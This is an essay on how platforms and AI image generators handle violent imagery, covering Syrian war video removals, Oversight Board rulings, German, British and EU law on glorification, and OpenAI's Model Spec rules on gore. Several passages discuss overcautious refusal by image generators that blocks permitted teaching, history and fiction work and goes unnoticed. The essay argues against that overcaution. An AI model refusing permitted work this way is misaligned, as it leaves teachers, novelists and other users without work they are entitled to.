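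CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) reports that YouTube removed at least ten videos posted by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths from air strikes, including one with no graphic content. YouTube reinstated them after Airwars complained on Twitter, some with a minimum viewing age of 18. A spokeswoman said that with so many videos the company sometimes made "the wrong call". YouTube also said that people reviewed almost every flagged video before it came down, so the software was not solely responsible for the removals.

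Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reports that by June 2020, 361,061 (21%) of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos that the Syrian Archive had saved were no longer online. Their owners may have deleted some of these or made them private. The Archive still has all of them on its own servers, but videos that disappeared before anyone copied them are lost and can't be counted.

Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen-journalist, filmed the war in Syria until the Islamic State group executed him for it at the age of 21. AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) reports that YouTube's software mistakenly erased his page in 2017, three years after his death. The page, which a friend called "an entire archive of our life", could not be restored because Billah was dead.

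Whether Facebook restores content it has removed seems to depend largely on whether a user appeals. In the first three months of 2020 it took down 25.5 million pieces of graphically violent content. Users appealed about 480,000 of these removals, fewer than 2%, and Facebook restored 119,500, roughly a quarter of those appealed. It restored only 1,500 without an appeal. People presumably appeal more often when they have a good case, so the error rate among the other removals was probably lower than a quarter. Still, probably more than 1,500 of those roughly 25 million removals were mistakes.

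The removals also matter to courts. In August 2017, while activists were trying to get their channels back, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering prisoners. Human Rights Watch says the court's warrants against him were based largely on seven social media videos of killings, some posted by his own unit.

### How the platforms changed their rules

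In October 2016, a month after the napalm affair, Facebook announced that it would allow more pictures that broke its rules if they were newsworthy or important to the public interest. The company, now called Meta, still has this "newsworthy allowance". Its staff weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. They can put a disturbing picture behind a warning screen and limit it to adults, according to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*. Any user's post is eligible, and Meta says it doesn't presume that anyone's speech is newsworthy, including politicians'.

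Meta documented 44 of these decisions between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. One decision can cover many posts, such as every post that contains a certain phrase. Even so, an exception that staff apply so rarely can't do much for an unknown person who posts a phone video of an air strike.

YouTube's exception is broader and covers content with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. It predates the Syrian removals, since YouTube was already telling CNN in 2017 that it allowed graphic videos with "news or documentary value" and that context was "king". YouTube therefore applied a good rule badly when it shut the Syrian channels.

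Meta also pays for an independent panel, the Oversight Board, which can overrule its decisions on particular posts. The Board's ruling on a Russian poem concerned a photograph much like the one in request A. In April 2022 a user in Latvia posted a picture of a dead body lying face down in a street, compared the Russian army in Ukraine to the Nazis, and quoted a poem that calls for killing fascists. Meta removed the post, then restored it with a warning screen over the picture. The Board overturned the removal and also rejected Meta's view that the picture, in which no wounds were visible, broke its rule on graphic content, according to the Board's Ukrainian summary of the decision, *Вірш російського поета*.

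The lack of gore was a good reason to drop the warning screen from a real photograph of a dead man, but it would not make the fake news photograph in request A acceptable.

In December 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed injured and dead children after a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and the other showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her during the Hamas attack of 7 October. Meta had removed both videos, then restored them behind warning screens after the Board took up the cases. The Board said the videos might be of significant public interest and that removing them could limit access to information about the war (Weatherbed, 2023, *Meta’s Oversight Board says it unfairly removed videos of Israel-Hamas war*). It accepted the warning screens but not Meta's decision to stop recommending the videos to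 other users. The experiments on blurred pictures found that most people click through such screens, so a screen limits a video's audience far less than a block on recommendations does.

Meta moved further away from automatic removal in January 2025, when it cut back its automated scanning. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

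### A generated video of Haifa

All these pictures were real, and the companies were wrong to remove them. In March 2026, however, the Board ruled on a generated video that Meta had left up (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city that Iranian missiles were hitting at the time. The page had 161,000 followers and presented itself as a news outlet, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The video had more than 700,000 views.

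Six users reported the AI-generated video. Meta's software sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had more cases than they could handle and never reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. The news agency AFP had already debunked a nearly identical video, and this one showed unrealistic white birds. When the Board asked about a label, Meta replied that too much time had passed for one to be useful.

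The Board decided that Meta should have left the video up with a label reading "High Risk AI". Under its rules, Meta removes false content only if it is likely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, which the Board thought unlikely here. The Board added that misleading people is not in itself enough reason to restrict speech. Some members wanted more than a label, because Meta's labels don't stop its systems from recommending a video. The video disappeared anyway after the Board's questions prompted Meta to investigate the people behind the page and disable their accounts for faking their identity and manipulating engagement.

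A label is a reasonable response for a host, but this one depended on the deceiver admitting the deception or an employee noticing it. Meta could label still pictures automatically from data in the file, but not videos. The page was also eligible to earn money from its audience. Tress reports in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* that X targeted that motive in 2026, during another war involving Iran, by saying it would stop paying users who posted generated war footage. This may discourage people who fake war footage for money, but not governments.

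### Exceptions for fame, purpose and publisher

The platforms make exceptions for a picture if it is famous, if someone is using it for a good purpose, or if a trusted publisher posted it, but each of these exceptions has a serious fault.

When it was taken, the napalm photograph was an unknown picture of a naked child. It became famous only because editors at the Associated Press decided that it mattered more than their rule on nudity. A platform that spared only iconic pictures would delete the next such photograph before it could become famous. Famous photographs can also be inaccurate. Khaldei staged his Reichstag photograph and later scratched out one of a soldier's two watches because wearing two suggested looting.

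An exception based on purpose can protect an unknown picture, but a platform can't tell the purpose from the picture itself. Al-Werfalli's unit presumably posted its videos to frighten or impress people, and prosecutors used the same footage to seek his arrest. The platform has to rely on what the uploader writes. People who film an air strike may not explain why they posted it, and anyone spreading an execution video for pleasure can easily write "for documentation".

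Hansen and Index on Censorship argued, partly from the rights of publishers, that Facebook should not overrule Aftenposten's editors, who had considered the photograph and decided to print it. A rule based on that argument would have protected Aftenposten, but not Egeland, who had posted the picture first, or the Syrians. It would also have protected some sources that didn't deserve it. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against the Islamic State group posted a YouTube video of an air strike near Mosul, with a caption that wrongly called the target a car-bomb factory. An Iraqi man, Bassim Razzo, recognised the buildings as his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. A list of trusted publishers would include official sources like the coalition.

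For a generator, fame is the weakest of the three. If a user asks it to recreate the napalm photograph, it should refuse, however famous the source, because it would be making a new picture of a naked child. The original is easy to find, so a new version would add nothing to the record. The generator could draw the road, the smoke and the frightened faces instead.

Knowing the purpose of an image is more useful to a generator than to a platform that hosts images, because the user is there to answer a question. A teacher can say which account of a massacre the drawing should follow, and the generator can adjust it. The user may lie, but the answer still shapes what the generator makes. For request C, the realistic gunshot wound for medical training, a developer could also give more latitude to accounts it has verified as belonging to hospitals, since verification is better evidence than a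 user's unsupported statement. The developer should not require a hospital account, though, because a volunteer who teaches first aid in a village hall has the same need and doesn't have one.

### Whether refusing to generate does the same damage

When an image generator refuses a request, no court loses evidence and no family loses a record of its street, as can happen when a channel like Al-Mutez Billah's is lost. Developers therefore have more freedom to refuse requests than platforms should have to delete footage. The risk to the record comes from the images and videos that generators produce. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged to be probably AI-generated. The prison really had been attacked, but anyone who wanted to deny it could now point to the video as a fake.

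In the most famous of these cases, the removal of the napalm photograph in 2016, Solberg worried that children would grow up with a history from which someone had edited the unpleasant parts. Destruction of the record was not the complaint, since the Associated Press owned the photograph and Aftenposten could print it across the front page while arguing about it. An image generator can cause the kind of harm Solberg described by refusing to depict violence.

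Suppose a teacher illustrates a history course with generated drawings, and the generator draws markets, ships, harvests and coronations but refuses to draw massacres, floggings and public executions. The pupils would see pictures of trade but only read about killing, so they would get a less vivid sense of the violence, though nobody intended this. A graphic novelist would have the same problem if the generator drew everything about a civil war except the fighting.

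A generator that refuses to depict atrocities also limits teaching about poorly documented victims more than teaching about well-documented ones. A lesson on the Vietnam War can use photographs, but there are none of the killing at Sand Creek or of most massacres in history.

This argument is limited because teachers can still use old drawings, testimony and human illustrators, and novelists can draw scenes themselves. It is also an argument against refusing subjects, not against every restriction on how to show them. A generator that refuses any request containing the word "massacre" blocks the subject, but one that offers a charcoal drawing instead of a photorealistic picture of bodies in a current war still allows it.

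Mistaken refusals are also much harder to notice than mistaken removals. Hansen could show readers the photograph that Facebook had deleted, and the prime minister could repost it, so people could see that the company was wrong. If a generator refuses a teacher's request, the teacher has only the request to show. A developer that waits for a public outcry will therefore miss most of its mistaken refusals, and should regularly review a sample of everything it refuses.

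## Glorification: how laws and rules define it

Companies write rules like the one that caught Khaldei's Reichstag photograph mainly to stop people from celebrating killers, but it is harder to tell whether someone is celebrating a killer than whether an image shows a flag.

Glorifying violence means presenting it, or those who commit it, as admirable or worth imitating. Glorification is easy to confuse with graphic detail, gratuitousness, trivialisation (presenting violence as less serious than it is) and incitement (urging people to commit violence). Any of these can occur without glorification, and vice versa.

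| Notion | A picture that has it but doesn't glorify | A picture that glorifies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic detail | A surgical manual's close-up of a gunshot wound | A smiling gunman with a halo and no blood |
| Gratuitousness | A leaflet against knife crime that shows a victim's intestines, when a bandaged arm would do | An armed group's recruiting poster that shows only a raised rifle |
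| Trivialising | A cartoon that treats a savage beating as slapstick and makes the attacker look a fool | A solemn painting of an executioner carrying out a noble duty |
| Incitement | A plain notice that gives a family's address and tells readers to burn the house down | An old engraving that celebrates a medieval king for massacring a town |

Gratuitous pictures and glorifying pictures need different remedies. A generator can fix a gratuitous picture by leaving out some of the injuries, but doing the same to a picture that glorifies a massacre may make the massacre easier to admire.

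### Germany's section 131 and "The Evil Dead"

Section 131 of the German Criminal Code bans some depictions of violence. Regensburg's *Beschlagnahme Gewaltdarstellung 131StGB* reproduces the wording of December 2003, which makes it a crime to distribute a depiction or show it in public if it meets three conditions:

1. It shows cruel or otherwise inhuman acts of violence.
2. The victims are human beings or humanlike beings.
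3. It glorifies or trivialises such violence, or it presents the cruelty in a way that violates human dignity.

The ban also covers making such a depiction in order to distribute it, so it could apply to someone who generates a picture for that purpose. *Rechtsgrenzen der Gewaltdarstellungen* (2017) notes that the ban doesn't apply to reporting on current events or history.

Cruelty here describes the violence itself. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1992), in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 20 October 1992*, defined violence as cruel if it inflicts particular pain or agony and shows that the attacker is merciless. It is inhuman if, for example, the attacker enjoys killing people in cold blood. Many photographs of real massacres show violence of this kind. These photographs are illegal only if they also meet the third condition, which concerns how the picture presents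 the violence.

The court was ruling on Sam Raimi's horror film *The Evil Dead*, in which three women and two men visit a cabin in a forest and play a tape of incantations. All but one of them become possessed, and those who are still human fight off the others with an axe and other weapons. The FSK, the German film industry's own ratings body, certified in November 1983 that the film did not break section 131, although it conceded that some of the violence was brutal and inhuman. The film opened in February 1984, and in July Munich prosecutors ordered its confiscation throughout the country, according to Ars Electronica. A Munich court agreed with the prosecutors in 1985, finding that the film trivialised violence and violated human dignity.

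A distributor then cut the film and submitted the new version for a rating, but the Munich courts confiscated that version too in 1989. The local court described close-ups of a burning face and of men dismembering a body whose limbs still twitched. It objected that the film showed crude violence luridly and for its own sake, to entertain people and stir their emotions.

The Constitutional Court's judges watched the film and reversed the decision. They held that "human" in the law meant biologically human, so courts could not extend it to zombies. Parliament later added "humanlike beings" to the law to close this gap. In a separate case, a court ruled that the attacker doesn't have to be human, so a picture of a robot torturing people could break the law.

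The judges also held that lurid depictions of violence don't violate human dignity just because they contain a lot of violence or serve no further purpose. Otherwise the law could not distinguish an illegal film from an ordinary adventure or crime film. A depiction, whether real or fictional, violates dignity only if it is designed to create or strengthen an attitude that denies people the respect owed to every human being. Examples are violence shown to give viewers sadistic pleasure or to make a group of people appear worthless.

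The lower courts had not shown that *The Evil Dead* encourages viewers to approve of its horrors. The Federal Constitutional Court thought viewers would probably identify with the people fighting the possessed, and might find the exaggerated gore ridiculous. In effect, the Munich judges had shown only that the film was gratuitous, which was not the offence. The ruling was about dignity and didn't define glorification. But to judge whether a picture glorifies violence, it also helps to ask whether it leads viewers to approve of the violence and whom they are likely to identify with.

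Switzerland's law is closer to a ban on gratuitous violence. Article 135 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937; English text at droit-bilingue.ch) covers depictions of extreme violence that lack "reasonable cultural or scientific grounds" and seriously offend basic human dignity. The maximum sentence is three years. A developer who copied this approach would have to ask every user who wants extreme gore for a cultural or scientific reason, and many people who want a horror poster simply like horror. *Rechtsgrenzen der Gewaltdarstellungen*, by contrast, argues that the terms in German law are hard to apply and allow too much depiction of violence.

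### Praise that invites imitation

Britain's main law on glorification can apply to a picture that shows no violence. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, to publish a statement that encourages terrorism. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an official who reports on the country's terrorism laws, writes in *Explanation of offence* (2026) that a statement can be an image. It has to reach members of the public, and a reasonable person would have to understand it as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism.

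Glorifying terrorism, which includes praising or celebrating it, counts as indirect encouragement only if members of the public could infer that they should copy the conduct "in existing circumstances". A poster celebrating the French Resistance for blowing up railway lines praises sabotage, but nobody would conclude from it that they should do the same today. The reviewer's example of glorification is circulating an image of the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, and calling him a "hero".

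Prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about doing so, but not that anyone was encouraged. A publisher accused of recklessness has a defence if the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and if this was clear in all the circumstances. This defence has not come up in any reported case.

According to *U.K.'s Offense of Glorifying Terrorism* (2010), the provision on glorification was apparently meant to fill a gap in existing law. The gap was presumably praise that doesn't tell anyone what to do. In *How does the law criminalise words or actions*, barristers at the London chambers 6KBW point out that a related offence is broad enough to cover someone who forwards an email with an attachment glorifying terrorist acts. The conditions about imitation and state of mind also apply to that offence, and they keep both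 offences from covering all praise.

They also exclude some praise that many people find appalling. In July 2026 the security minister said that an extremist preacher who had mourned Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in an admiring post did not meet the threshold for an offence (Prinsley, 2026, *‘Support for terrorism going unpunished’ shadow justice secretary warns*). This is consistent with the wording of the Act, because someone can mourn a leader admiringly without telling others which of his acts to copy.

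The government has commissioned a review of the offence, according to the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The Reviewer's *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how the law should operate online and whether it needs to change. The offence currently covers publishing, so a user who generates a poster and keeps it on a laptop doesn't commit this offence. The user could then commit it by posting the poster online, and the developer doesn't control whether that happens.

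### The European Union's exemption for education and art

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) provides for removing terrorist content, not for punishing the people who post it. Once an authority issues a removal order, a hosting service normally has one hour to comply. Glorification counts as terrorist content only if it advocates terrorist offences and causes a danger that somebody may commit one, whereas the British offence does not separately require such a danger.

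The regulation exempts material that people share with the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to counter terrorism. It also protects polemical and controversial views in public debate. To prevent abuse of these exemptions, it requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of sharing the material. It covers only services that store material and make it available to the public, so it doesn't cover a generator that delivers a picture to a single user. A public gallery of users' pictures on the same company's website could be covered.

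The regulation's binding definition requires advocacy and danger, so depicting an attack doesn't by itself count as glorification. The preamble blurs this distinction by referring to material that glorifies terrorist activities "including by disseminating material depicting a terrorist attack", which could be read to mean that showing an attack is a way of praising it. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, includes critics' worry that authorities could use the passage against any post that comments on an attack.

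FRA interviewed officials, hosting companies, academics and civil society groups about the regulation. Interviewees from every group considered incitement, and glorification in particular, the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Some officials said that their national law has no such concept and that they would not know how to apply it.

The exemption has had few tests so far. One official told FRA about a video that would have been clear terrorist content if a university had not been sharing it for teaching. Others described people presenting propaganda as journalism or education to avoid removal. Another official said of educational platforms that "we don't touch them, if we know them", a policy that helps a university much more than a teacher with an unknown blog.

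### Film ratings and OpenAI's rule

The British Board of Film Classification, which gives films age ratings, has no general test for glorification in its guide to violence. The closest criteria are whether a film glamorises easily available weapons, such as knives, and whether it shows dangerous techniques in enough detail to copy. Films rated 15 should not dwell on pain or suffering. For films rated 18, the board thinks adults should be free to choose their entertainment unless the material risks harm to individuals or society.

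If the context justifies it, the board allows occasional gory images in films rated 12, for example to show medical detail, and the strongest gory images in films rated 15, for example to depict war. It may give a lower rating to injuries from an operation than to similar injuries from an attack.

Humour usually lowers a film's rating. *The Suicide Squad* (2021) contains beheadings and bodies torn apart, one of them by a humanoid shark, but the BBFC rated it 15 because comedy and fantasy reduced the impact. Members of the public who took part in the board's research agreed. In Germany, a comic treatment could count against a picture, because trivialising cruel violence is one of the grounds for a ban. The two approaches measure different things, since a joke may make a killing less disturbing to a 15-year-old while also making it seem unimportant.

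Humour does not always earn a violent film a lower rating. In *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019), a likeable stuntman slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face has caved in. The BBFC rated the film 18 despite its "outrageous humour", partly because a protagonist commits the violence. The German judges also recognised that it matters whether viewers identify with the attacker or the victim.

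OpenAI's rule covers a narrower subject than the BBFC's criteria. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from praising violent extremist agendas. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rule under the heading "Do not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence". OpenAI has a separate rule on gore, which allows it in some contexts.

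OpenAI gives an example of propaganda that remains unacceptable even with a disclaimer. This is sensible, because a recruiting poster marked "for illustration only" can still recruit people. The British defence of non-endorsement is similarly demanding, because it must be clear in all the circumstances, including how the person published the picture, that they did not endorse it.

### Five hard examples

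A heroic war memorial presents people who fought as admirable, so by the definition above it often glorifies them. If a memorial didn't count as glorification because most people approve of it, "glorification" would just mean praise that one dislikes. It is better to admit that some glorification is acceptable and look at what the memorial praises soldiers for. Most memorials honour soldiers for their courage, or simply for having died.

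A few words can turn an ordinary memorial into one that glorifies an atrocity. In 1909 Colorado put up a monument outside its capitol with a bronze Union soldier and a list of battles that included Sand Creek. The statue itself was an ordinary heroic figure, but the list honoured a massacre as a battle, and more than ninety years passed before the state added a plaque to correct it. A generator should draw a memorial to a town's war dead, but not one that celebrates soldiers for killing unarmed families.

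Action films make fighting look exciting and skilled fighters look admirable. *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* (2021), which the BBFC rated 12A, has a long fight on a moving bus that shows off the moves in slow motion and doesn't focus on injuries. This is mild glorification of violence, but the hero is defending himself and a friend, and a poster of the scene doesn't suggest that viewers should start fights. A developer that refused every picture of an admirable fighter would have to refuse pictures of most superheroes and of Saint George fighting the dragon.

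Suppose a history teacher wants to show a class a real Nazi recruiting poster. The lesson would not glorify what the poster glorifies, and the German exemption for history and the European exemption for education are meant for cases like this. But the teacher doesn't need an image generator, because museums and archives have the originals. A new poster in the same style would have no value as a historical source, and outside the classroom it would be new Nazi propaganda. If the lesson is about technique, the generator could make a poster for an invented country, so that pupils can spot the low viewpoint, the sunrise and the absence of victims for themselves.

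A satirical poster borrows the style of propaganda to mock it. For example, it might show a general in a heroic pose, covered in medals, standing on a heap of skulls. One way to tell that this is satire is that the general's admirers would want the skulls removed. If the mockery is only in the caption, as it was when Goya wrote "Great deeds!" under three mutilated corpses, it can be lost if someone shares the picture without the words. A generator can make satire safer by putting the mockery in the picture itself.

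The last example is a portrait of a killer as a saint, with a gold halo, folded hands and no blood. A gore filter would not flag it, and section 131 would not cover it because it doesn't show an act of violence. Section 140 of the same code, however, punishes public approval of murder if it is likely to disturb the public peace. The portrait is still plainer praise than any of the other examples, and it closely matches Ofcom's example of a post depicting a murderer as saint-like.

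### Whether glorification is only in the eye of the viewer

Critics of rules like these argue that glorification depends entirely on the viewer. Some people admire what others find repulsive, and officials then apply the word to causes they dislike. *The Evil Dead* gives this argument some support, since the FSK and the Munich courts read the same law and reached opposite conclusions about the film.

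There is also evidence of political bias. FRA found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Even when officials act fairly, whether praise is illegal may depend on decisions that have little to do with the praise itself. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) describes a chant at British marches in support of the Houthis, who were attacking ships in the Red Sea. The government had never banned the Houthis because a ban might have interrupted humanitarian aid to Yemen, so the chant did not break the law against inviting support for a banned group.

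This objection is partly right, but it confuses whether a picture praises someone with whether that person deserves praise. People who disagree about a guerrilla leader can still agree that a poster shows the leader from below, in golden light, above the words "Follow this example". They can also see whether the victims have faces, or whether the body count appears as a score. Several of these features together are good evidence of praise.

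Visual signs of glorification can mislead. Marcus Harvey's painting *Myra* (1995) is a portrait nearly four metres high of Myra Hindley, who took part in the murders of five children. Harvey copied a notorious police photograph and built up the face from prints of a child's hand, which makes it hard to look at Hindley without thinking of the children. The painting's size might still suggest a tribute, and the mother of one of the victims protested against it. A system that checked only for a large, central face would probably misjudge the painting, while someone who looked at all of it would be more likely to judge it correctly.

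Political views can influence judgments about whether a person deserves praise. A developer can reduce this influence, but not remove it, by basing the rule on conduct rather than on lists of banned organisations. The rule could reasonably cover anyone who deliberately killed unarmed civilians, whether a far-right gunman, a jihadist or a soldier at Sand Creek. The developer can also check for bias by requesting the same heroic poster for killers with different ideologies and comparing the refusals.

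Some experts in FRA's report would prefer to ban certain content, such as images of beheadings, whatever the context. Such a ban would be easier to apply consistently, but it would remove evidence of war crimes, including videos like those that led to the warrant for al-Werfalli. It also would not cover the image of the killer with a halo. For addressing glorification, a rule that requires judgement is still better than a precise ban on particular content.

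### Request E: a mass murderer as a hero

In request E, the user explicitly asks for a poster that presents a real mass murderer as heroic, so the picture's attitude is clear. Some officials FRA interviewed said glorification is straightforward to identify when material praises specific past attacks or the people who carried them out. The reviewer's example of the Christchurch killer is nearly identical to this request.

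Whether the poster would be illegal is less certain. British law defines terrorism partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so a poster of someone who killed for money would fall outside section 1. A heading about "extremist agendas" doesn't obviously cover such a killer either. A developer's rule should also cover killers who have no such cause. The students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 belonged to no terrorist movement, but later school shooters have studied and admired them.

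The main reason to refuse such a poster is the risk of imitation. The gunmen who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, in 2019 and a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 both named the Christchurch killer as an inspiration. Some murderers do want to follow earlier ones, but these attacks don't show that a poster would have influenced them. Hall expects terrorists to exploit AI-made images, but considers radicalisation by chatbots the hardest problem that generative AI raises for terrorism law. The risk from one poster is probably small, but a supporter could use a popular generator to make hundreds of variations in an afternoon, and victims' families could come across any of them.

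How long ago a killer lived can affect whether an image generator should depict him as a hero. Genghis Khan's armies slaughtered whole cities, and Mongolia has a 40-metre statue of him on horseback. A heroic poster of him glorifies a man responsible for mass killing, but none of his victims' children are alive to see it, and few people would take it as advice to imitate him. The British condition about imitation in existing circumstances explains why a poster of a recent killer is different. Under that condition, the passage of time matters less if the killer has a modern following, so a heroic poster of Hitler should be treated the same way as one of the Christchurch killer.

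Purpose matters less for the poster than for most violent pictures. A film-maker may need one for the bedroom wall of a character who is turning to violence. That use is legitimate, but the same poster would work just as well for someone who admires the killer. An invented killer would serve the scene without adding to a real one's fame. For a news article or a lesson about the attack, the generator could make a plain, unflattering illustration of the killer or a picture of people laying flowers for the victims.

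The generator should refuse request E, even if the user offers to add a disclaimer. It can't make the poster less violent, because the poster contains no violence. The user can still discuss the killer, read about the attack and ask for a picture that doesn't celebrate it.

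## What the rules of image generators allow

Most of the rules that developers have written fall between refusing every violent picture and making any that is legal. Either policy would be easier to apply than these rules, because it would avoid most of these judgements about gore, praise and purpose.

### Refusing all violence

The argument for a total ban is that violent pictures do harm, that a generator can't verify the context that would make one acceptable, and that users lose little by going without.

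Some violent pictures do cause harm. A realistic picture of a woman being murdered can terrify her, and a fake photograph of bodies in a city at war can mislead people who have family there. But there is little evidence that invented gore does lasting damage to an adult who asked for it. The evidence therefore supports refusing threats and fakes, which are a small part of what a total ban would cover. The ban would also miss request E, the poster of a mass murderer as a hero, because the poster shows no violence.

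The claim about context is nearly always true, since anyone can type "for medical training". How much this matters depends on what a liar would gain. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a man who says he is 41, has two daughters, and wants the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get manipulative messages by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Someone who lied in request C, which asks for a realistic gunshot wound for medical training, would get only a picture of an imaginary person's thigh.

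A developer can ask who would be hurt if the stated purpose of a request were false. If the user in request F lied about the person in the photograph agreeing to appear beaten, the image would harm a real person. The horror poster in request D would have no obvious victim, even if it were just a gory picture and not for a film.

OpenAI has used similar reasoning for text. Its *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who might be preparing for a holiday or building explosives. OpenAI trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, which depends less on guessing the user's intent. An image generator can similarly make a picture safer by leaving out a real face, a place name or the look of a photograph.

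The third claim, that users lose little, is the hardest to assess. Archives, picture libraries and human illustrators can meet many needs, but a ban on all violence would cover a boxing match, the martyrdom of a saint, a lion killing a zebra and a leaflet about road accidents. Broad filters can also have unintended effects. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training pictures and added narrower ones for particular categories, partly to reduce an imbalance between women and men that DALL·E 2's filters had caused. The filtering of violent pictures may not have been the main cause of that imbalance, since the filters also removed sexual ones.

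A total ban on violent images suits some products. An app that makes colouring pages for six-year-olds has no need to draw a beheading. Its developer already knows who the audience is, and that is better evidence of context than a user's unsupported claim in a prompt.

### Refusing nothing legal

The opposite argument is that toolmakers aren't responsible for what their customers do, and that a user refused by one generator can go to another.

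A developer that runs an image generator is more like an illustrator who takes commissions than a pencil manufacturer. Nobody blames a pencil manufacturer for a threatening drawing, but the manufacturer never hears what the customer wants to draw, and the pencil doesn't supply any of the details. If a man asked an illustrator for a lifelike picture of his ex-wife with her throat cut, most people would think it wrong to draw it, even if the man was the one who sent it to her. The comparison with an illustrator is imperfect because no employee reads most of the requests a generator receives, but the developer can still have software check them.

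The pencil comparison fits better when people download a model and run it on their own computers, because the developer never receives their requests. But the developer still chose the training pictures and decided to release the model.

Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* reports that in December 2025 the centre asked OpenAI about allegations that people were using Sora, its video generator, to make videos exploiting human suffering, and that Sora's watermark was very easy to hide. OpenAI replied that people make such videos with many tools, so dealing with deception "requires an ecosystem-wide effort". It also listed its own measures, including visible watermarks and internal systems for recognising its videos. This is a reasonable way to raise the point about other tools, since they limit what one company can achieve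 but the company still has to do its part.

Refusing a request can prevent some harm even when other tools are available, because people differ in how much effort they will make. Someone who wants a cruel picture of a colleague on impulse may give up after one refusal, while a determined stalker will install another program. The availability of other tools is also as much a reason to refuse requests as to allow them, because if a harasser can easily go elsewhere, so can a horror fan, and refusing them both does little harm.

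Relying on the law also leaves gaps. Much of the relevant law, including the British offence of encouraging terrorism, applies only once somebody publishes or sends a picture, when the developer can no longer take it back. Laws also vary so much between countries that a developer following them exactly would need separate rules for German and American users.

The argument for allowing violent pictures is strongest when the people in them are invented and nobody is likely to mistake the pictures for records of real events. If a developer can't say who might be hurt by such a picture, its image generator should normally make it.

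### Joanne Jang's case against blanket refusals

OpenAI became more permissive in 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from that February, says that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. In March the company added image generation to GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the launch rules in a personal essay.

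*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes OpenAI's move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang gives three reasons for the change. Employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, because users always have purposes the employees never imagined. People shouldn't have to justify small everyday benefits, such as a joke shared with friends, against hypothetical worst cases. And developers rarely consider what people lose when an image isn't made.

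Two of Jang's examples are relevant to gore, though none include it. In the first, the model used to refuse requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI therefore tried to separate its staff's discomfort from actual harm. By that distinction, a severed hand on a horror poster may disgust people without harming them, but sending a woman a picture of her own corpse harms her by frightening her. In the second example, OpenAI decided not to ban the swastika completely, because it also appears in educational and cultural settings, and worked on better ways to detect harmful uses. But the company chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved minors.

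The argument about uncounted losses is sound but hard to use. Nobody knows how many lessons or novels went without a picture, so a supporter of looser rules can assume the loss is as large as they like. Reviewing a sample of refused requests would give at least a rough estimate. A permissive rule also doesn't stop OpenAI's employees from deciding for other people. When they allowed pictures of public figures by default, they made that choice for every politician and actor the model could depict.

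OpenAI responded with an opt-out list for people who did not want the company to generate their likeness. In a short criticism published that April, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) argued that a more powerful and less censored tool worsens fears about deepfakes. It also noted that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

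An opt-out is especially poor protection against violent pictures, because the person has to know about the list and act before anyone makes the picture, which a murdered person can't do. The opt-out also applies to people the model can draw from their names alone, but for a private person, as in request F, the user supplies the face by uploading a photograph. One commenter on Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for people who aren't public figures. Image generators should show a real person beaten or killed only if that person has opted in.

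OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* calls the unauthorised use of people's likenesses "highly context dependent" and gives this as a reason to keep investing in tools that show where a video came from. Such tools help viewers who might be deceived, but they would have done little for Caitlin Roper, who already knew that the videos depicting her death were fake.

### What counts as permitted gore

The October 2025 Model Spec bars "extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where it is appropriate. The rule covers visual content, text and audio. The introduction to that section also gives educational and medical settings as examples of such contexts.

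OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Model Spec by authority. Nobody can override a root rule, such as the one against praising violent extremist agendas. The gore rule is one level lower, at the system level. OpenAI can change it for a particular product or for users of a certain age, but users and companies that build on its models can't. A firm that makes software for surgeons therefore has to rely on the medical exception. After many people asked for a mode for adults, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to allow gore in "age-appropriate contexts".

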